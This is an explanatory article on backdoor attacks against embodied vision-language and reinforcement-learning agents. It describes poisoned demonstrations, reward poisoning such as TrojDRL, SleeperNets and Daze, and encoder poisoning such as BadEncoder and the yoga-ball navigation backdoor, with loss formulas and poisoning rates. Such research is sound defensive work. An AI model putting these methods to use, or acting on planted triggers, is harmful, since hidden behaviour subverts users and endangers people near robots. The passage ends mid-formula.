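# Backdoor attacks that control the actions of vision-language embodied agents

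## What a backdoor in a vision-language agent is

An embodied agent perceives an environment and acts in it, in simulation or with a robot body. A backdoor is a rule that someone plants in the agent's model before deployment to change its behaviour only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be an object in view, a pattern in the image, a word in the instruction or a particular state of the robot. Without the trigger, the agent works as its user expects, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the rule.

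In *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor* (2024), He, Chen and colleagues planted such a rule in an agent that follows written directions through photographic scans of real houses. In one example, the directions lead from an exercise room to a dining room, and the route passes a yoga ball. An ordinary agent continues past the ball, but the backdoored agent stops once it comes into view, regardless of the remaining directions. The ball is the trigger, and stopping is the target action, which is what the attacker wants the agent to do when the trigger is present. In houses without the ball, the backdoored agent reaches its destinations about as often as an ordinary one.

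A yoga ball makes the agent stop only because training linked the two. Since the trained model already contains this link, a ball in the right room is enough to trigger the attack, and the attacker needs no access to the robot, its camera or the directions at that moment.

### What the agent chooses from

A backdoor works through the agent's normal outputs, so those outputs limit what an attacker can make the agent do. In vision-language navigation, the task in the yoga-ball case, the agent moves between fixed points in a house. At each point it receives views in all directions and chooses from a handful of options, which are the adjacent points and "stop". If it picks a point, it jumps directly there, without outputting any steering commands. An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within three metres of the place the directions describe.

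A vision-language planner chooses from a larger set of more meaningful actions. It is a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text and produces text) that selects high-level skills, such as "pick up the cup", for other software to execute. Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) describe this loop in *BEAT* for agents in simulated homes. The prompt contains the user's instruction, a list of permitted actions, a record of earlier actions and their results, and the current camera frame. The model writes an answer, a program extracts the named action, the simulator executes it, and a new frame starts the next round. The prompt leaves out earlier frames because current models reason poorly over long series of images. Once a trigger object leaves the view, it can therefore affect later choices only through the written record of earlier actions and their results.

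Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, map camera images and an instruction directly to robot motor commands, without using named skills. For an arm with a gripper, *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents each command as seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for the gripper, from 0 (open) to 1 (closed). The model issues such commands several times a second. To move a knife, an attacker needs a planner to output only a few well-chosen phrases, but needs a VLA to output a long series of small movements that fit together.

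### How a motor command becomes a token

Language models produce tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary, but motor commands are continuous quantities. *RT-2* (2023) proposed an influential method of writing each command as a short string of integers and training a vision-language model to produce that string as if answering a question. *OpenVLA* (2024) applied the same idea to an openly released model with seven billion parameters, which researchers have since used to test most attacks on VLAs.

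The conversion uses separate bins for each dimension of the command. The developers take the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of that dimension's values in the training demonstrations and divide it into 256 equal bins, numbered 0 to 255. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme movements from stretching the range and making every bin coarser.

Suppose the range for sideways movement runs from −20 mm to +20 mm per step. Each bin is then 40/256, or about 0.156 mm, wide. A command of +6 mm is 26 mm above the bottom of the range, and 26 divided by 0.15625 is 166.4, so the command falls in bin 166. When the robot runs, the model outputs the token for bin 166, and software converts it to the middle of that bin, 6.02 mm. The rounding error is at most 0.08 mm. Gripper commands work the same way. On a range from 0 (fully open) to 1 (fully closed), fully open is bin 0, fully closed is bin 255,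 and 0.9 falls in bin 230. If a robot takes joint angles instead of hand movements, each joint gets a token in the same way.

The 256 action tokens need room in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer of Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, keeps only 100 slots free for new tokens, so the developers overwrote its 256 least-used tokens. They then trained the model by next-token prediction, as for text, but counted only the action tokens towards the loss. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which tests such models on a physical UR5 arm, describes this as recasting robot control as language modelling. The mapping is imperfect because, as *MolmoAct* (2025) points out, neighbouring bins mean nearly the same movement, whereas the borrowed text tokens are unrelated to one another. MolmoAct keeps the 256 bins but assigns neighbouring bins to similar symbols.

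Some target actions take up very little of the model's output, which is useful for a backdoor. Letting go of an object, for example, is one token out of seven. RT-2's string also contains a separate field that ends the episode, similar to the navigation agent's "stop".

Producing tokens one at a time is slow, however. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), OpenVLA takes 0.33 seconds to produce a single seven-number command on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Many newer systems predict a short sequence of commands at once, called an action chunk. The original method would need 56 consecutive passes through the model to produce a chunk of eight commands. The paper's variant, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts the whole chunk in one pass. It also replaces the action tokens with a small network that turns the language model's final internal values directly into motor values.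 Training minimises the average absolute difference between these motor values and the demonstrated ones.

The paper measured the effects of chunking and continuous output separately on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. The original scheme completed 76.5% of tasks on average. Predicting chunks of discrete tokens in parallel raised the average to 90.2%, and switching to continuous values raised it to 95.3%.

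Several other recent VLAs use a different method, flow matching, to output continuous chunks. The model starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement. *Pri4R* (2026) describes this design in the π series, where a dedicated action component does the refining. X-VLA and SmolVLA also use flow matching, according to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), and SmolVLA produces 50 actions at a time in ten refinement steps. Some models still use tokens. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) covers two, π0-FAST and UniVLA, that first compress a stretch of movement with a discrete cosine transform (also used in JPEG compression) and then encode the result as tokens, so no token corresponds to one motor at one moment.

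An attack that manipulates bins cannot work on a model without them. Li and colleagues compared attacks across models in *AttackVLA*, and two of the methods ran only on the models with bin-based tokens. Chunks also allow a single triggered frame to control several actions. In OpenVLA-OFT, it can control eight, because the model carries out a full chunk of eight commands before processing a new image.

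### How the agents learn

In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) divide a modern VLA into a visual encoder, a language model and an action decoder. An encoder turns an image or text into a vector (a list of numbers) called a feature. OpenVLA's visual encoder cuts the camera image into patches and computes a feature for each one, and a small projector then converts these features into a form that the language model accepts. Everything the language model receives about a ball on the floor comes from these features, so if someone alters the encoder to produce unusual features for a ball, every later part of the model works from the altered features.

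To say whether two features are alike, researchers often use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. For u and w = (−4, 3), it is 0. Real features have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same. Training that minimises 1 − cos(u, v) turns the two vectors towards each other.

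Cross-modal alignment uses such a measure to match images with text. Encoders in the style of CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, train on many captioned images. Training pulls the feature of each image towards the feature of its own caption and pushes it away from the features of other captions, so the features of a photograph of a door and the words "a door" end up close together. This helps a robot follow instructions about objects it has never handled. Training can also, in principle, move the features of a chosen group of images towards the feature of a particular phrase, such as "stop".

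What the agent does with its features comes from imitation learning, reinforcement learning or both. Imitation learning trains a policy (the mapping from observations to actions) to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. The survey by Li, Yin and colleagues gives the usual loss, in which o stands for what the agent has observed up to step t, l for the instruction and a for the demonstrated action:

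loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, l)

If the policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.8, that step adds 0.22 to the loss; at a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30. Minimising the loss makes the demonstrated actions likely, whether or not the demonstration was good.

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and after each one receives a reward, a number computed by the designers' formula. Training makes actions more likely when a high total reward tends to follow them, and a discount factor usually shrinks later rewards. Navigation agents are often trained with imitation learning first and then reinforcement learning. HAMT, one of the ordinary agents that He and colleagues used for comparison, reached its destination on 55.5% of test routes after imitation learning alone and on 65.9% after both.

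Training methods that learn from demonstrations or rewards have no other information about what the user wants. An attacker can poison the training objective by changing the labels, the reward or the encoder's training goal for inputs that contain the trigger. Ordinary training on that objective then produces the backdoor.

### Backdoors, adversarial inputs, jailbreaks and plain mistakes

The idea comes from image classification. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that labeled stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them. Its accuracy on clean images dropped by less than one percent, so a customer who tested it on such images would have had little reason to reject it.

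An adversarial input can look just like a trigger and produce the same behaviour, but the attacker does not alter the model. In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) took navigation agents that others had already trained and optimised the appearance of a 3D object until it made the agents stop early or follow a route of the attacker's choosing. An onlooker could not tell an agent that halts in front of one of these objects from the agent that halts at the yoga ball. Showing the object to a clean copy of the model reveals the difference. A yoga ball should have no special effect on the clean copy, whereas the optimised object exploits a weakness that copy already has.

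Gu and colleagues called adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models" and expected backdoors to remain possible even after those bugs were fixed, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat inputs with those properties differently. A backdoor uses the network as intended. Making a model less sensitive to tiny or strange changes in an image therefore does not prevent a learned response to a normal ball.

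A jailbreak also leaves the model unchanged. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, define it as an attack that gets past a model's safety mechanisms or ethical constraints so that the model produces output it should have withheld. For example, a user might word a request so that a household planner performs a task its safety training should have ruled out. The attack happens entirely in the input, at the time of use. *StepTrigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors in legged robots, makes the same distinction between jailbreaks and backdoors. The two are confused mostly when a backdoor has a text trigger, since both attacks then consist of words in an instruction. But a trigger word does not have to persuade the model. In one experiment in *AttackVLA*, part of the trigger is the word "magic", which would not get a request past a safety filter and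 works only on a model that has learned to respond to it.

Embodied agents also fail often without any attacker. A planner that Zhan and colleagues trained only on harmless demonstrations completed 17% of its trigger-free tasks in one of their two simulators. Such an agent will often fail with a vase or a knife in view, even when the object has nothing to do with the failure. Unfamiliar objects can also distract a clean model. To show that a backdoor is responsible, an experimenter has to compare the suspect model's behavior with and without the trigger, and preferably also run a clean model on the triggered scenes.

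### Measuring whether the attacker has control

Nearly every study reports a clean success rate and an attack success rate. The clean success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes when no trigger is present, which shows whether the backdoored model would pass for a normal one. The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials that end in the attacker's intended result, which each study defines differently.

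He and colleagues measure how often the agent stops when the trigger is in view. They led the agent along the correct route during these tests to make sure it met the trigger, so the rate doesn't measure how often an agent finding its own way would come across the ball. Zhan and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the knife is on the sofa in the final state of the simulated home. If the planner switches to the attacker's goal but fails to get the knife there, the attack counts as failed. They also report a false triggering rate, the share of trigger-free trials in which the backdoor activates anyway.

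Untargeted attacks have the loosest definition, since they only make the task fail, whereas a targeted attack produces a behaviour the attacker chose. For attacks that stop a VLA from finishing its task, *AttackVLA* defines the attack success rate as one minus the task success rate. This rate includes failures that would have happened without an attack.

In an invented example, a robot arm is told to put a cup on a plate, but the attacker wants the cup in the bin. Each row gives the outcomes of 100 rollouts (complete runs).

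| Model | Trigger | Cup on plate | Cup in bin | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | absent | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Clean model | present | 72 | 1 | 27 |
| Model A | absent | 79 | 0 | 21 |
| Model A | present | 5 | 2 | 93 |
| Model B | absent | 79 | 1 | 20 |
| Model B | present | 5 | 88 | 7 |

Models A and B both have an attack success rate of 95% by the untargeted measure. The clean model, which nobody has attacked, still scores 28% when the trigger object is on the table. If an attack counts as successful only when the cup ends up in the bin, model A scores 2%, model B 88% and the clean model 1%.

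Model A does respond to the trigger. Its completed tasks fall from 79 to 5, and the clean model's rows show that this drop is far too large for a distracting object to explain. But the attacker doesn't control what the robot does instead. The 93 other outcomes might be a dropped cup, a frozen arm or a hand waving over the table. An arm can fail to put a cup on a plate in many ways, and bad lighting or a bent gripper can cause most of them. Cups hardly ever end up in the bin by accident, so finding 88 of them there is strong evidence that someone chose that outcome. Untargeted attacks can still be harmful, since a robot that drops things when triggered can hurt people.

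The yoga-ball agent falls between these cases. It performs an action the attacker chose, but every successful navigation also ends in "stop", so a clean agent will sometimes stop at the same spot. The convincing measure of the attack is therefore how much more often the backdoored agent stops there than a clean agent does.

In all of these demonstrations, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves in laboratory experiments. He and colleagues worked in scanned houses, Zhan and colleagues worked in simulated ones, and *AttackVLA* reports experiments in simulation and on one physical arm. These experiments show that the attack is possible, but not that anyone has used it on a robot in service. A lack of known victims would not show that no one has, because a model with a working backdoor passes the checks that most buyers would think to run.

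## Where a training objective can be poisoned

An attacker can train a backdoor rule like the yoga-ball agent's into a model by poisoning the action labels, the rewards or the encoder's alignment objective, depending on which of these they can access.

Some attackers can only contribute data, and the victim unknowingly builds the backdoor into their own model by training on it. Others control the training process, either because a customer has hired them to run it or because they have software on the machine where it runs. After training, an attacker can still alter the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and pass on the altered copy.

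### Poisoned action labels

Access to data is enough to poison labels. In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues turn an ordinary robot demonstration into a poisoned one by placing an object in the camera images, adding a word to the instruction and replacing the recorded movements with a sequence of the attacker's choosing. They mix a few of these into the clean demonstrations. The imitation loss then has two terms:

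loss = −(1 − α) · E_clean[log π(a | x)] − α · E_poisoned[log π(a\* | x\*)]

E stands for an average over examples, x for the images and instruction, and a for the demonstrated action. The starred symbols are the triggered input and the target action. α is the poisoning rate, the share of examples that are poisoned, which Li and colleagues set to 4%. They write the two terms without weights, but merging the examples into one dataset weights each term by its share of the data. The clean term keeps the model useful, while the poisoned term trains it to produce the target action when the trigger appears. Because both terms adjust the same model parameters, their gradients can conflict. The attacker doesn't need to control the training code, since anyone who trains on the merged dataset minimises both terms.

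A poisoned label doesn't guarantee a backdoor. The model chooses actions from features alone, so it can act differently in triggered scenes only if their features differ from those of clean scenes.

Take a simplified navigation agent with a fixed encoder and two actions, "stop" and "forward". In 20% of its training examples the trigger is present and the label is "stop". The other 80% are clean and have the label "forward". Suppose the encoder misses the trigger completely and gives every example the same feature. The model must then predict the same probability of stopping, p, for all of them, and its average loss is

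L(p) = −0.2 ln p − 0.8 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.2/p + 0.8/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.2. The best possible prediction is therefore 0.2 for "stop" and 0.8 for "forward", with or without the trigger. An agent that takes the most probable action always goes forward, even though a fifth of its examples are labeled "stop". An agent that samples its action from these probabilities stops in 20% of scenes whether or not the trigger is present, so it has no backdoor either.

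Longer training can't fix this, because p = 0.2 is already the optimum, with a loss of 0.50. If triggered scenes had distinct features, the model could learn the right label for every example and bring the loss close to zero. When training also updates the encoder, this potential reduction in loss pushes the encoder towards representing the trigger, whereas a frozen encoder can't change.

Real encoders usually fall in between. Suppose one feature value occurs in 60% of triggered scenes and 5% of clean ones. The table divides all training examples accordingly.

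| Feature value | Triggered, label "stop" | Clean, label "forward" | Best stop probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75 |
| Absent | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.08 / 0.84 ≈ 0.10 |

The agent now stops whenever the feature value is present. The value is present in 60% of triggered scenes, so the attack success rate is 60%. The 0.75 is only the model's confidence when the feature is present. The agent also stops wrongly in 5% of clean scenes.

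Adding poisoned examples would hardly help this attacker. The feature value is 12 times as common in triggered scenes as in clean ones, so "stop" becomes the more likely action once the poisoning rate exceeds 1 in 13, or about 7.7%. Between that rate and about 70%, the success rate stays at 60%, because the encoder still misses the trigger in the other 40% of triggered scenes. At a poisoning rate of 4%, the stop probability would be only one third, and the agent would ignore the trigger. An attack at 4% works only if the feature value is more than 24 times as common in triggered scenes as in clean ones. An attacker who can poison only a little data therefore needs a trigger that the encoder represents very distinctly. Real models are more complex than this example and can combine thousands of feature entries, so they often have something distinctive to use.

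Poisoned demonstrations can reach a victim through shared datasets. The survey by Li and colleagues describes Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions and 22 kinds of robot, which developers use to train general-purpose models. Nobody has reported a backdoor in it, but developers who use it have to trust many contributors. The survey also describes an attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset to a commercial fine-tuning service. The service freezes most of the model and trains a small set of added weights, which is enough to embed the backdoor without giving the attacker access to all the parameters.

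### Poisoned rewards

Reinforcement learning has no labels to falsify, so the attacker changes the rewards instead. For an action a in state s, the total reward the agent can expect is

Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, V(s′) the total reward the agent can expect from there on, and γ the discount factor. The best action is the one with the highest Q. By changing r only where the trigger is present, an attacker can change which action is best there and leave the ranking of actions elsewhere largely intact.

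In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) poisoned the rewards of agents that play Atari games, which they believed to be the first such attack on deep reinforcement learning. They put a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the corner of some game frames and changed the reward in those frames to +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. The penalty is necessary because training strengthens an action according to how much better it is than the average action in the same state. If every action earned +1 in a triggered frame, the agent would learn to expect a reward when it sees the patch, but not which action to take.

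The experiments included a stronger and a weaker attacker. The stronger is a company that trains the agent on a customer's behalf and can also override the agent's actions during training, so that the target action comes up often enough. The weaker supplies only the training environment and can change what the agent sees and which rewards it gets. In the targeted attacks, poisoning 20,000 of 80 million states (0.025%) could be enough, and the agents took the target action in 99–100% of triggered frames. When the patch was shown continuously in the game Breakout, an ordinary agent lasted 723 frames on average before losing a life, while the backdoored agents lasted 24 with the stronger attacker and 26 with the weaker one. Without the patch, the backdoored agents did about as well as the ordinary agent. Smaller patches needed more poisoned frames, which fits the calculation above if the network's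 features capture a small patch less distinctly.

#### Why fixed rewards are not enough

A reward of ±1 works only if the consequences of the target action are not too bad. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) illustrates this with a tiny task. From the starting state, an ordinary action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, forever. The target action ends the task with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ordinary action is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

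If the trigger is in the starting state and the TrojDRL rewards apply, the target action is worth 1 and the ordinary action is worth −1 + 9 = 8, so the agent still prefers the ordinary action. To change that, the attacker would need a bonus and penalty of more than 4.5 each, or more than 49.5 each if the discount factor were 0.99. Large fixed bonuses can also harm the agent's normal performance. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) gives an example in which an agent can reach its goal by a short or a long route, and the long route becomes the better one because triggered states give a bonus.

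Their attack, also called SleeperNets, adjusts the reward to whatever comes next. In a triggered state, the agent receives

r = 1 − γV(s′) for the target action, and r = −γV(s′) for any other action.

Substituting this into the formula for Q cancels the term for future rewards, so the target action is worth exactly 1 and every other action exactly 0. In the tiny task, the place that gives a reward of 1 per step has a value of 10, so the ordinary action now receives −9 immediately and 9 later, for a total of 0. A further correction to the reward just before the triggered state keeps the poisoned rewards from affecting the value of clean states.

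The attacker can't know V(s′), the value of the next state, while the agent is still acting. SleeperNets therefore waits until an episode has finished, estimates the values from the rewards that followed, and edits the stored record before the training algorithm uses it. This requires access to the victim's training machine.

#### What the guarantees assume

Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy for this altered task is optimal in triggered states exactly when it always takes the target action there. They also prove that it is optimal in clean states exactly when it would be optimal there in the original task. Any algorithm that finds an optimal policy will therefore plant the backdoor and preserve normal performance.

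The proofs depend on strong conditions. Triggered states must never occur naturally, and each must correspond to exactly one clean state. The algorithm must reach an optimal policy, which deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee. The attacker must know the true values, whereas the practical attack uses only estimates. The altered rewards must also have no size limit. An everyday trigger object such as a yoga ball violates the first condition because it can appear in clean training scenes. Rathbun and colleagues say that the attack can still succeed if such states are rare enough.

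SleeperNets reached an attack success rate of 100% in all six environments tested, which included simulated driving, robot navigation, stock trading and two Atari games. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents kept at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's return. In a simulated highway merge, a version of TrojDRL that did not alter the agent's actions during training reached an attack success rate of 57.2%.

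The missing limit on rewards turned out to matter most. Natural rewards in the Atari game Q\*bert lie between 0 and 1, but in the *Adversarial Inception* experiments, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced values from −5 to +6. Many training programs routinely clip or rescale rewards. When Rathbun and colleagues kept the altered rewards within the natural range, SleeperNets fell to 55.6% on Q\*bert and 0% on Frogger, but still reached 100% on Breakout, where a single wrong move seldom matters.

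Their replacement, Q-Incept, also changes the stored actions. It picks steps at which the agent did well, adds the trigger to the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then learns that the target action led to the good outcome. In the tiny task, the target action is now worth 1 + 9 = 10, against 9 for the ordinary one. The new proof covers rewards within the natural range, but it assumes that the attacker can identify the best action in each state, which Q-Incept only estimates. At the higher of two poisoning rates, the attack's success rate reached 100% in five of seven environments, but only 61.6% in the highway merge, where rewards are never negative and a crash ends the episode. Because Q-Incept falsifies the record of what the agent did, it resembles label poisoning as much as reward poisoning.

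#### Attacks with less access

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a stored dataset of past observations, actions and rewards, without new trial and error. An attacker therefore needs only access to the data to plant a backdoor. The attack in *CS-GBA* (2026) adds a trigger to selected records, replaces their actions and raises their rewards, and the victim then trains on the altered dataset.

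*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Daze that needs no access to the rewards. The attacker publishes a simulator, and the victim computes the rewards separately. When the trigger appears and the agent picks the target action, the simulator continues as if the trigger had never been there. If the agent picks something else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a few steps. Random actions usually score badly, so the victim's own reward function penalises the agent for not taking the target action. The attack's guarantee assumes that random behaviour is never optimal, which holds for most tasks robots are trained to do. Triggered states must again be distinct from normal ones.

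With the trigger in 1% of steps, Daze achieved success rates of 92.4% to 98.5% on three simulated control tasks. The trigger in these tests was an extra number in the agent's input, so the agent didn't have to recognise anything in an image. Success rates were similar on two simulated tasks with depth-camera images, at 92.3% and 93.2%. When the trained policies were moved to physical robots and the trigger was present, a wheeled TurtleBot accelerated into another robot at a crossing, and a Fetch robot turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball it was delivering. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) also reports successful attacks on a physical TurtleBot3 with printable triggers.

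These experiments used game-playing agents and fairly small controllers that follow no written instructions, so their success rates may not carry over to large vision-language models. The mechanism does apply to navigation agents that go through reinforcement learning after imitation. If an attacker has poisoned only the labels and the trigger appears during a later stage with unpoisoned rewards, stopping early will score badly, and training may gradually remove the rule to stop at the trigger.

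### Poisoned encoders

The proofs for reward poisoning require triggered states to be distinct from clean ones. A trigger that adds an extra number to the input always meets this requirement, but an agent with a camera can only tell the states apart if its encoder gives them different features. In the 20/80 example, the attack failed because the encoder gave both kinds of scene the same feature. An attacker who can influence the encoder can make those features differ.

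Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, give the usual loss for the image-caption matching that trains CLIP-style encoders. For image i in a batch of pairs, it can be written as

lossᵢ = −ln [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. Suppose τ is 0.1, the batch has only two captions, and an attacker has paired a photograph of a hallway with a caption about basketball. If the photograph has a similarity of 0.1 to this caption and 0.5 to the other, the loss is about 4.0. If training raises the similarity to the basketball caption to 0.8 and lowers the other to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.001, so the false pair has a strong effect on the features the model learns.

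Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, used poisoned image-caption pairs to plant a backdoor with access only to the training data. They added a small checkerboard patch to various photographs and gave each a caption about the target, such as basketball. An attacker could publish such pairs online, where developers collect training images and captions without checking each pair by hand.

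When an image is paired with a false caption, training could move the image's feature towards the caption's, or the caption's towards the image's. The attacker can't control which happens, and only the first helps if the trigger is visual. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, because changing the features of all of them is harder than changing the model's response to the patch, the one thing the images share.

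When Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 of 3 million pairs, or 0.01%, their attack had a success rate of 50% in zero-shot classification, which compares an image's feature with the features of possible text labels and needs no further training. The models' accuracy on ordinary images did not fall measurably. Images with the patch had an average pairwise similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for natural images. The encoder had learned to give triggered scenes a recognisable feature of their own, which did not happen in the failed attack in the 20/80 example. Making the model misclassify one particular photograph took far fewer poisoned pairs, with three out of 3 million giving a success rate of 40%.

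The researchers also found that the backdoor sometimes worked in zero-shot classification but failed when they trained a simple classifier on the encoder's features, which they could not explain. This may matter more for a robot than their more prominent findings. An embodied agent resembles the second case because its policy learns from demonstrations or rewards what to do with the features. If the encoder represents a patch as a basketball, the robot acts as if a basketball were there, but its later training determines whether it stops, grasps or carries on. To get a particular action, the attacker has to predict how the policy will respond to the false feature or poison the policy's training as well.

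BadEncoder, which Jinyuan Jia, Yupei Liu and Neil Gong published in 2021, starts from an encoder that someone else has already trained. The attacker picks a reference image of the target, for example a stop sign, and continues training the encoder with a pair of losses. Write f for the original encoder, g for the altered one, x for a clean image, x\* for the same image with the trigger and r for the reference image:

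attack loss = −average of cos(g(x\*), g(r))

usefulness loss = −average of cos(g(x), f(x))

The attack loss moves the features of triggered images towards the feature of the reference image, and an additional term keeps that reference feature close to its original value. An encoder that gives every image the same feature would satisfy the attack loss but be useless. The usefulness loss prevents this by keeping the features of clean images close to their original values, so that systems built on the old encoder continue to work. The yoga-ball attack by He and colleagues uses a comparable pair, an anchor loss and a consistency loss.

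Later researchers have extended both approaches. Kuniyilh and Machacy describe attacks that optimise the trigger for contrastive training, BadCLIP for models that combine images and text, and an attack in which one participant in shared training poisons the common encoder. They also report that defences developed for ordinary classifiers often fail on contrastive models. Their success rates need some caution, because they list more than 90% for Carlini and Terzis without giving the poisoning rate, while the original result at a poisoning rate of 0.01% was 50%. They also say the backdoors carry over to classifiers trained on the encoder, which seems to conflict with the failures that Carlini and Terzis observed.

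According to the survey by Li and colleagues, most VLAs reuse an encoder trained on image-text pairs, and developers usually freeze it or adjust it only lightly to preserve what it has learned. A backdoor in the encoder would therefore have a good chance of surviving. OpenVLA, SpatialVLA, π0 and π0.5 all use encoders from the same family, SigLIP. A poisoned encoder that popular could end up in many robots whose builders never dealt with the attacker, though nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with SigLIP.

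### What each attacker needs to reach

An attacker can change finished weights directly, without any training. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes one such attack on reinforcement-learning agents, InfrectroRL, which edits the parameters of a trained policy without using any data. BadEncoder also starts from finished weights, but its attacker needs images and computing power to continue the training.

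| Attack | What the attacker alters | Access needed | How the backdoor reaches the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned demonstrations, Li and colleagues | Images, instructions and actions | Data | The victim trains on the demonstrations |
| Poisoned captions, Carlini and Terzis | Image-caption pairs | Data | An encoder developer trains on web data |
| Offline reward poisoning, *CS-GBA* | Stored observations, actions and rewards | Data | The victim trains on the stored dataset |
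| Daze, Rathbun and colleagues | What the simulator shows and does | Part of the training process: the simulator | The victim trains in the simulator |
| TrojDRL, weaker attacker, Kiourti and colleagues | Observations and rewards | Part of the training process: the environment | The victim trains in the environment |
| TrojDRL, stronger attacker, Kiourti and colleagues | Observations, rewards and actions | The whole training process | The hired trainer delivers the model |
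| SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues | Records of observations and rewards | Training process: the victim's machine | The victim's own training run produces it |
| Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues | The same records, plus actions | Training process: the victim's machine | The victim's own training run produces it |
| BadEncoder | The encoder's features | Finished weights, with further training | The victim builds on the altered encoder |
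| InfrectroRL, in *Plan2Cleanse* | The policy's parameters | Finished weights | The victim deploys the altered policy |

The route also determines what evidence the victim has. Someone who trained on poisoned demonstrations can inspect the files. A victim of Daze can read the simulator's code if it is open, an immediate precaution that Rathbun and colleagues recommend but warn isn't infallible. With SleeperNets and Q-Incept, the original data and environment are clean, and the false records may exist only briefly on the compromised machine. A developer who downloads finished weights usually receives no training records and can examine only the model.

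## A navigation agent trained to stop at a chosen object

To build the yoga-ball agent, He and colleagues combined false labels, an altered encoder and a changed reward. They call this attack the IPR Backdoor, after the training stages it changes: imitation learning, pretraining and reinforcement learning. Their 2024 results cover two agents from 2021, HAMT and RecBert, which are purpose-built navigation networks that predate agents running on large vision-language models.

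Yang et al. describe an earlier attack on navigation agents trained by federated learning, in which many participants jointly train one agent. A malicious participant contributes poisoned data, and the shared agent learns to ignore its instructions and follow a series of visual triggers. He et al. wanted a trigger that could be an object already in someone's house.

He and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training process, including the encoder's pretraining, and uploads the finished agent to a platform where others download it. The attacker doesn't know the target house, but has either a photograph of an object in that house or an object to place there later. For the tests, they chose a yoga ball, a wall painting and a door, all from houses the agent never saw in training.

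The researchers trained on 61 scanned houses from the Matterport3D collection and tested on 11 others. The directions come from Room-to-Room (R2R), a dataset of 7,189 routes with three human-written instructions each. To make a triggered scene, the researchers pasted a picture of the object at a random position in a clean training view. In the main experiments, they poisoned 20% of each training batch.

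### What false labels achieve alone

The simplest part of the attack changes the labels. He and colleagues train the agent with what they call the See2Stop Loss:

See2Stop Loss = −ln p(stop), if the trigger is in view

See2Stop Loss = −ln p(correct next action), otherwise

This is the usual imitation loss with a false label wherever the trigger appears.

With these labels and no other change, HAMT stopped at the yoga ball in 75% of trials. Its clean success rate was 57.34%, so the false labels did not harm ordinary navigation. He and colleagues attribute the failures in the other 25% to the encoder. They plotted its features with t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a plane and places similar ones close together. Triggered and clean scenes lay mixed together, far from the text features that describe stopping. The encoder evidently registered the ball to some extent, since the agent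 stopped at it so often, but the difference between the features of triggered and clean scenes was too small to be reliable.

### Moving triggered images towards the word "Stop"

An attacker who controls the encoder can make that difference larger. BadEncoder does this by moving the features of triggered images towards those of a reference image, but no image obviously represents an action such as stopping. Because navigation agents also process text, He and colleagues instead use the text feature of the word "Stop" as the target, which they call the anchor.

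Write a for the anchor, f for the original image encoder and g for the altered one. As before, x is a clean view and x\* is a view with the trigger in it. The first of two new losses is

Anchor Loss = 1 − cos(g(x\*), a)

Like BadEncoder's attack loss, the Anchor Loss has a useless solution, because it is zero for an encoder that gives every image the same feature a.

Nothing in the formula requires this outcome, since an encoder that moves only the triggered views also scores zero. But a clean view and its triggered copy share most of their pixels, so training that changes the encoder's response to one tends to change its response to the other. The Anchor Loss contains no clean views, and therefore nothing in it counts against this side effect. The second loss, like BadEncoder's usefulness loss, keeps clean features close to their original values:

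Consistency Loss = 1 − cos(g(x), f(x))

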